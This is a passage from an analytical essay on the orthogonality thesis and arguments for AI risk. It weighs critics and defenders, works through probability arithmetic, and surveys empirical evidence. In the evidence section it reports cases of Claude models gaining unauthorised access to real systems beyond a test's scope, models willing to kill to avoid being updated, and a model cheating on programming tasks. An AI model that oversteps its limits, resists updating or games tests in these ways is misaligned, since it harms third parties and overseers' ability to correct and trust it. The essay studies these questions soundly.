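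Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to moral considerations may develop together. In that case, it might be hard to remove a machine's morality without damaging its intelligence. Dung points out that this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because it would make an immoral superintelligence unlikely but not impossible. But it would undermine the case for AI risk.

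Dung says that refuting the thesis itself would require showing that a system must have certain goals in order to have or learn certain abilities. He finds some evidence against such a requirement in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Developers can train a capable system on almost any reward, however pointless, and some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles endlessly because doing so collects points. Dung assumes that the reward determines the system's goal, but the coin experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that this is not always true. He also leaves open whether such varied rewards could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

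### Can the thesis be both trivial and false?

These doubters are a problem for critics who call the thesis trivial. If philosophers and well-informed bloggers argue about whether a superintelligence could have bad goals, the answer can hardly be too obvious to mention. Critics who call the thesis both trivial and false also seem to contradict themselves, because calling it trivial implies that it is true.

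In the trilemma, Belrose avoids the contradiction by calling the thesis trivial as a claim about what is possible and false as a claim about what will occur. Bentham's Bulldog and Aaronson mostly give reasons to reject the claim about what will occur, so Belrose could cite their arguments in support.

Belrose called even the claim about logical possibility "dubious" but easy to defend when making the motte-and-bailey accusation on the Effective Altruism Forum. If the claim is dubious, it isn't trivial. Belrose may have been thinking of the "unintelligible" part of the trilemma, since someone who regards goals as useful fictions could doubt that "any combination of intelligence and goals" means anything definite. If so, people who defend the claim are taking a side in a real dispute.

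"Trivial" can also mean either that a claim is too weak to support an interesting conclusion or that everyone already believes it. The possibility claim is too weak to support a conclusion about the probability of disaster, but not everyone has always believed it. Yudkowsky did not in 1999. One defender of the thesis says that it corresponds to the trivial reading in Belrose's trilemma, but would rather call it extremely obvious from their own perspective, because some people disagree with it.

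### How much should it change an estimate?

How much the claim matters to someone depends on what they believed before. Suppose a reader has probability *b* that intelligence guarantees benevolence, and thinks that otherwise there is a probability *m* that a superintelligence will be misaligned. A guarantee would reduce the risk to zero, so the reader's overall estimate of misalignment is

(1 − *b*) × *m*.

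If the reader then accepts the possibility claim, *b* falls to zero and the estimate rises to *m*. For readers who put *m* at 10%, the effect is as follows:

| Confidence that intelligence guarantees benevolence | Estimated risk before | Estimated risk after |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 70% | 3% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 9.9% | 10% |

The reader who was 70% sure of the guarantee should more than triple their estimate, while the reader who was 1% sure should hardly change theirs. So the claim can matter a lot to a newcomer but be almost useless in an argument between specialists, who mostly accept it already. Caplan was nearly in the position of the reader in the last row.

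All four readers end up at 10% because they started with that figure for a world without the guarantee. That figure does not come from the possibility claim. If they had put *m* at 0.1% or 50%, they would all have ended up there instead. To defend any of these figures, they would need evidence about how developers train AI.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, for example, thinks AI has about an 8% chance of ending humanity and gives the orthogonality thesis a 50% chance of being true. If all of the risk comes from the case where the thesis is true, the risk in that case is 16%, so accepting the thesis would double the estimate. By the same reasoning, the blogger argues that someone who is 99% sure we will all die should lower their estimate to about 50% if they give the thesis only a 50% chance of being true.

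The calculation makes the possibility claim look more powerful than it may be, because it assumes that someone who gives up the guarantee has nothing to put in its place. They might instead decide that intelligence *nearly* always brings benevolence. Suppose the reader who was 70% sure of a guarantee becomes 70% sure of a strong tendency that leaves only a 1% chance of misalignment. Their new estimate is

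0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%.

This is barely above the 3% they began with, even though they now fully accept the possibility claim. Someone persuaded by Aaronson's examples or Railton's hypothesis could reasonably respond this way. To move them to 10%, a defender of the AI risk argument would also have to argue against the tendency.

### Necessary but not sufficient

A premise is necessary if the conclusion can't be true without it, and sufficient if it is enough to make the conclusion true. A lottery ticket is necessary for winning but not sufficient. Learning that a friend has bought one removes a reason to be certain they won't win, but their chance of winning also depends on how many tickets there are.

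The fear that a superintelligence will destroy us because its goals are bad requires some form of the possibility claim, since this could not happen if every superintelligence had to have good goals. But Dung notes that the orthogonality thesis may be stronger than the claim that a superintelligence could have bad goals, and only the weaker claim is needed. For example, if no superintelligence could want paperclips but one could want unlimited power, that would count against Bostrom's thesis, but a superintelligence might still destroy us.

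Dung also points out that an AI might overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, by being better than us in a few strategically important areas. A guarantee that applied only to superintelligence would not protect us from such an AI.

This distinction helps explain why people disagree so much about how important the thesis is. Aaronson calls it a "central linchpin" of the case for doom and, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about the 2025 book, "one of the crucial underpinnings" of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. But Byrnes calls it "one little ingredient". Both descriptions can be accurate. The premise is crucial because the argument fails if no superintelligence can have bad goals. But it adds almost nothing to the probability of disaster for someone who already accepts it.

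A reader made a similar point in the Q&A after Garfinkel's interview. The reader thought that the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and eventual fast progress in AI were essential to any argument for AI risk, but that each needed further assumptions. For example, one would have to know that the orthogonality thesis applies to the method developers use, and have specific reasons to expect the kinds of goals that lead to dangerous behaviour. In the reader's view, the early arguments were like the beginnings of a scientific field, in which people start with a vague picture and fill in the details later, and the mistake was to treat that picture as the whole argument.

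Garfinkel agreed that the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses are insufficient rather than mistaken, but was less willing to say this about what the classic arguments assume about AI progress. Those arguments assume that progress will be sudden, extreme and concentrated in one place. If that is unlikely, he said, they contain a mistaken premise.

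## Do the risk arguments of 2025 and 2026 still depend on the disputed step?

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the best-known recent case for AI risk, bases its claim that bad goals are likely on a theory of how training gives an AI its goals, not on the orthogonality thesis. Such a theory is one of the further assumptions that Garfinkel's reader thought the early arguments needed. Some critics say there is almost no evidence for this theory. Others say it is really a counting argument, in which case the claim that bad goals are likely has less separate support than it appears to have.

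### What the book uses the thesis for

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the thesis in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book. They say the thesis is meant to answer the intuition that a superintelligence would find it stupid to pursue something humans consider boring. Their example is a machine that wants to make tiny titanium cubes, and their argument is essentially the one about aliens who pay for paperclips. The book also answers a more hopeful version of the intuition, that clever AIs will discover that the right thing to do is to help everyone flourish. *Resources for Chapter 5* lists this version among its topics.

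The authors add that none of this shows how easy or hard it is to create an AI with a particular goal. They do think current methods mostly instil strange preferences that nobody intended, but they say this point "isn't related to the orthogonality thesis". Another supplement, *Instrumental Convergence*, also separates what a superintelligence could want "in principle" from what current methods produce "in practice".

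Their wording is imperfect near the start of the orthogonality supplement, where saying that intelligence and goals "vary separately" sounds like the independence claim. But they then say that any way of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instil than others, which is almost exactly what Belrose says against the thesis.

### The argument from training

The book's separate argument for expecting bad goals goes roughly like this:

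1. Developers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust its parameters until its behaviour scores well.
2. Many different sets of drives would produce the same high-scoring behaviour.
3. The AI will therefore end up with a tangle of drives that fit its training but differ from what its developers intended.
4. Once it is much smarter, or has more control over its surroundings, those drives will lead it to do things it never did in training.
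5. What it wants most will then be a world with no place for humans, and it will be powerful enough to get it.

In a supplement on why training can miss its target, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, so nobody could tell which one the AI had by looking at the barn. The difference would matter a great deal if the AI were clever enough to get approving looks in some other way.

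The authors' main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, but most people don't want as many descendants as possible. Sperm and egg banks gave people a chance to have hundreds of offspring, and few were interested. The authors also ran an online poll about an imaginary offer in which, for $1, a million children born next year would each carry one of your chromosomes. About 49% of more than 1,500 people refused, and when the price was $10,000, only 30% accepted. The authors equate the offer to having 21,739 children, because humans have 46 chromosomes. But a parent passes on only 23 to each child, so the figure should be about 43,000, which makes the refusals more striking.

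The authors advise against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing" and Yudkowsky's Twitter followers aren't typical of the population. In any case, evolution supports the third step better than the fifth. It is a real example of a process that selected for one thing and produced minds that want others, although many people do still want children. But one example doesn't show how far such minds' goals usually end up from what was selected for.

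### Is this another counting argument?

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges accuses Yudkowsky and some of his readers of using a motte-and-bailey. Gyges accepts Bostrom's definition of the thesis as roughly correct. Gyges identifies the bailey as the belief that AI will almost certainly kill everyone because nearly all possible minds would, and says that people who hold this belief respond to challenges by saying they only meant that dangerous AI could exist, or that the danger is worth considering.

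Gyges compares the bailey to a creationist argument that useful proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. Evolution doesn't assemble each protein from scratch. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% alike, so one can evolve into the other fairly easily. AI developers don't start from scratch either, since they have earlier models to study and a huge amount of human writing.

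The comparison is a good reason not to picture AI development as a random draw, but it is less clear that Yudkowsky and Soares picture it that way. Gyges cites a 2013 post in which Yudkowsky states the thesis and warns that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing worthwhile. Gyges calls this "pretty conclusive", but Yudkowsky is describing what would happen if the goal were random, without claiming that developers will choose one at random.

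Gyges has a better case against the book's claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges reads "vanishingly unlikely" as a technical term for a probability that is effectively zero, and thinks only a comparison between the sizes of two enormous spaces could justify it. The phrase is also ordinary English for "extremely unlikely", and the book gives reasons that concern training. But those reasons don't justify such an extreme probability. If many sets of drives fit the training, we should be unsure which one an AI has. To be nearly certain it has a bad one, we would also need to know which sets training tends to produce.

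*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* argues that many possible goals could make an AI enjoy playing a friendly role, and that most of them would have bad or even deadly results if the AI pursued them hard enough. Counting only these goals is more reasonable than counting all possible goals, because it leaves out the ones that training would have eliminated. But the argument still relies on an unstated assumption about how likely training is to produce each remaining goal.

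Gyges finds another counting argument in the authors' remark that humans would not be an AI's "favorite things, among all things it could create". That criticism seems less fair. The authors imagine that the AI searches for the future it likes best, not that it picks one at random. The more alternatives it has, the less likely its favorite is to include happy humans, unless the AI's drives are partly about humans. Whether they are depends on the earlier steps.

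So the book does support the likelihood claim separately, though partly by counting, and the fourth condition for a fair motte-and-bailey charge is not met. Gyges also gives no example of anyone retreating from the likelihood claim to the possibility claim. In the supplement on orthogonality, Yudkowsky and Soares limit the thesis to what is possible and repeat their pessimism about training a few lines later.

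### Is AI training like evolution?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, dispute the analogy itself in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing that a person learns during their life. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They think gradient descent is more like the way a brain learns, and that what people learn is fairly predictable. For example, a child raised in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably agree.

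Yudkowsky and Soares had discussed this difference three months earlier, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, and concluded that it makes kind AI less likely. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, which is too little for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. They suggest that evolution's shortcut was to make people who really care about friendship and honesty. This shortcut is less necessary in gradient descent because a model can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so training could produce a system that talks like a friend without being one.

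Neither argument settles much. The child in the first argument already has human social instincts, which Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI lacks. Their story about friendship is a guess about evolution, and they admit that biologists don't yet have a complete theory of how such traits arose.

Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out another difference between evolution and AI training. Evolution could not have made humans care directly about genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept until recently. A language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in its training, so developers can try to train it to care about them. Knowing what these words mean doesn't make a model care about honesty or helpfulness, but it makes training more likely to produce a model that does.

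Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also complain that no observation could count against the book's theory. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training didn't cover, and hardly ever catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its motives. The critics reply that many motives could also explain why a colleague brings cookies to the office, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence.

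The reply works against anyone who infers bad motives merely from how many bad motives are possible. But we know that few colleagues are poisoners because we have a lot of experience of colleagues, and we have none of superintelligent machines. That is a reason to be unsure about the machines' motives, but not to call good ones vanishingly unlikely.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the insistence on empirical evidence in the Mechanize essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu. But they say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about current systems.

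### What trained systems have done

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence of this kind, though mostly on the book's website. They list six cases, including a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", a model that cheated on programming tasks, and a test by the AI company Anthropic in which nine out of ten models were willing, or at least acted willing, to kill a person in an imaginary scenario to avoid being updated. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu answer that all six kinds of behaviour are human, not alien.

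The critics are right that these cases are poor evidence for alien goals. But the likelihood claim is only that AI has a substantial chance of having goals that conflict with human interests, and a superintelligence's goals would certainly conflict with them if they were Hitler's. Their stronger point is that such behaviour is rare.

One experiment from 2025 gave some support to both sides. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The trained model gave malicious or disturbing answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions, most of which had nothing to do with code. The original model never gave such answers to those questions. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a class on computer security, the effect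 disappeared.

The result shows that training can change a system's behaviour far more widely than its developers expect. It also suggests that bad traits tend to occur together, so good ones might too. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this a favourable update, "albeit a minor one". They doubt that what the model treats as "good" would still be good if a superintelligence pursued it to the limit. Evidence like this does therefore change their view, but only slightly.

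Tests of hacking ability in 2026 produced more worrying results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test and did things that affected real people and organisations.

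Anthropic also searched its own records for similar behaviour. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

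The rates of nine in 43 and four in 481 million differ so much mainly because they measure different things. The institute gave a model a hacking task and a live connection every time, whereas most of Anthropic's transcripts probably offered no chance to break into anything. The first figure is too high to use as a general rate of misbehaviour, and the second is a poor guide to what a model does when it gets the opportunity. Neither figure shows what the models wanted, because a system that cared only about completing its task might break the same rules as one that wanted power.

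Before these incidents, Carlsmith thought that AI systems had mostly misbehaved for understandable reasons, such as finishing a task or trying to be helpful. He also complained that people who worry about alignment often count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy.

Some evidence for optimism comes from a test, discussed in the LessWrong post *Alignment will happen by default*, in which an AI could make an illegal trade using inside information. The rate of misconduct fell close to 0% when instructions strongly discouraged this and rose close to 100% when they strongly encouraged it. The post's author concludes that the model was trying to do what people wanted and had been unsure what that was. If so, clearer instructions would solve many problems, but only those that somebody anticipated. Even a rate close to 0% could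 still mean a lot of misconduct for a system that millions of people use.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the known failures are far too mild to support a forecast of catastrophe. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow humanity. He also asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

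The possibility claim weakens this last piece of evidence. A machine that didn't care about people could give the same answer, so a good answer mostly shows that the system understands the question. But that possibility doesn't show that GPT-4o was indifferent to people, and it doesn't answer Thorstad's point about the size of the known failures.

This evidence bears on how likely AI is to have bad goals, but not on whether anyone argued badly that it would. If someone inferred in 2014 that AI would probably have bad goals just because it could have them, a model breaking into a real company's systems in 2026 doesn't improve that inference.

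### Carlsmith's less certain case

Carlsmith takes the danger seriously but finds Yudkowsky and Soares too confident. He thinks it quite plausible that current methods give AI systems strange motives, and he accepts that an AI that optimised the whole future for slightly wrong values would leave almost nothing of worth. But he doubts that strange motives would lead an AI to try to take over.

The book's reason is that an AI with a great many preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. This is plausible arithmetically. If an AI has 100 unrelated preferences, each with a 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one is insatiable is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. But Carlsmith sees no strong argument in the book for expecting so many different preferences. More importantly, an insatiable preference gives an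 AI a reason to seize power, but the AI might also be strongly averse to the actions required or afraid of failing. Thorstad similarly says that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares overlook this because they assume a superintelligence could take over so easily that even a slight wish for more would be enough to make it do so. He thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to seek power, even if it doesn't share all our values. They could also limit its opportunities to do harm.

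He still finds the situation alarming, because companies will want AI that pursues long-term results with determination, and restrictions will often get in the way of those results. For example, a system told to make money without breaking the law would make more if it found a way around the legal restriction. He says that relying on smarter-than-human AI with alien drives to turn down chances to gain power "seems extremely dangerous".

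Carlsmith's earlier report shows how much of the probability depends on each premise, and is the source of the six-step breakdown that the reviewer of *What We Owe the Future* used to reach 35%. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, Carlsmith estimated in 2021 that AI had roughly a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070, and raised this to more than 10% a year later. His original estimates for the six steps were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%.

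The third step, that aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to use, requires something like the orthogonality thesis, since misaligned AI must be possible. The thesis itself isn't one of the steps, and someone could be certain of it and still give the third step almost any probability. The probabilities of the other five steps multiply to about 13%, so the total is 0.5% if the third step has a probability of 4%, 5% at 40%, and 13% if it is certain. The fifth step, that humanity permanently loses power, affects the total just as much, and it is mainly about how powerful AI becomes and how well people can contain it.

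### Good goals or limited abilities?

This difference between goals and abilities was central to a dispute about Anthropic's models in 2026. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company argued, based partly on experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones, that its models were "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment affecting all their behaviour. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

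Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for the evaluation group METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

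The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied entirely on an internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed parts of it, but the reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions.

Their reason for agreeing greatly affects any forecast. Suppose that a catastrophe requires an AI to have both dangerous goals and the ability to act on them, and that the chance of both is 0.1%. There could be a 0.2% chance that the AI has dangerous goals and a 50% chance that an AI with such goals could succeed, or a 50% chance of dangerous goals and a 0.2% chance of success. If later models became so capable that success was certain, the risk would rise to 0.2% in the first case and to 50% in the second.
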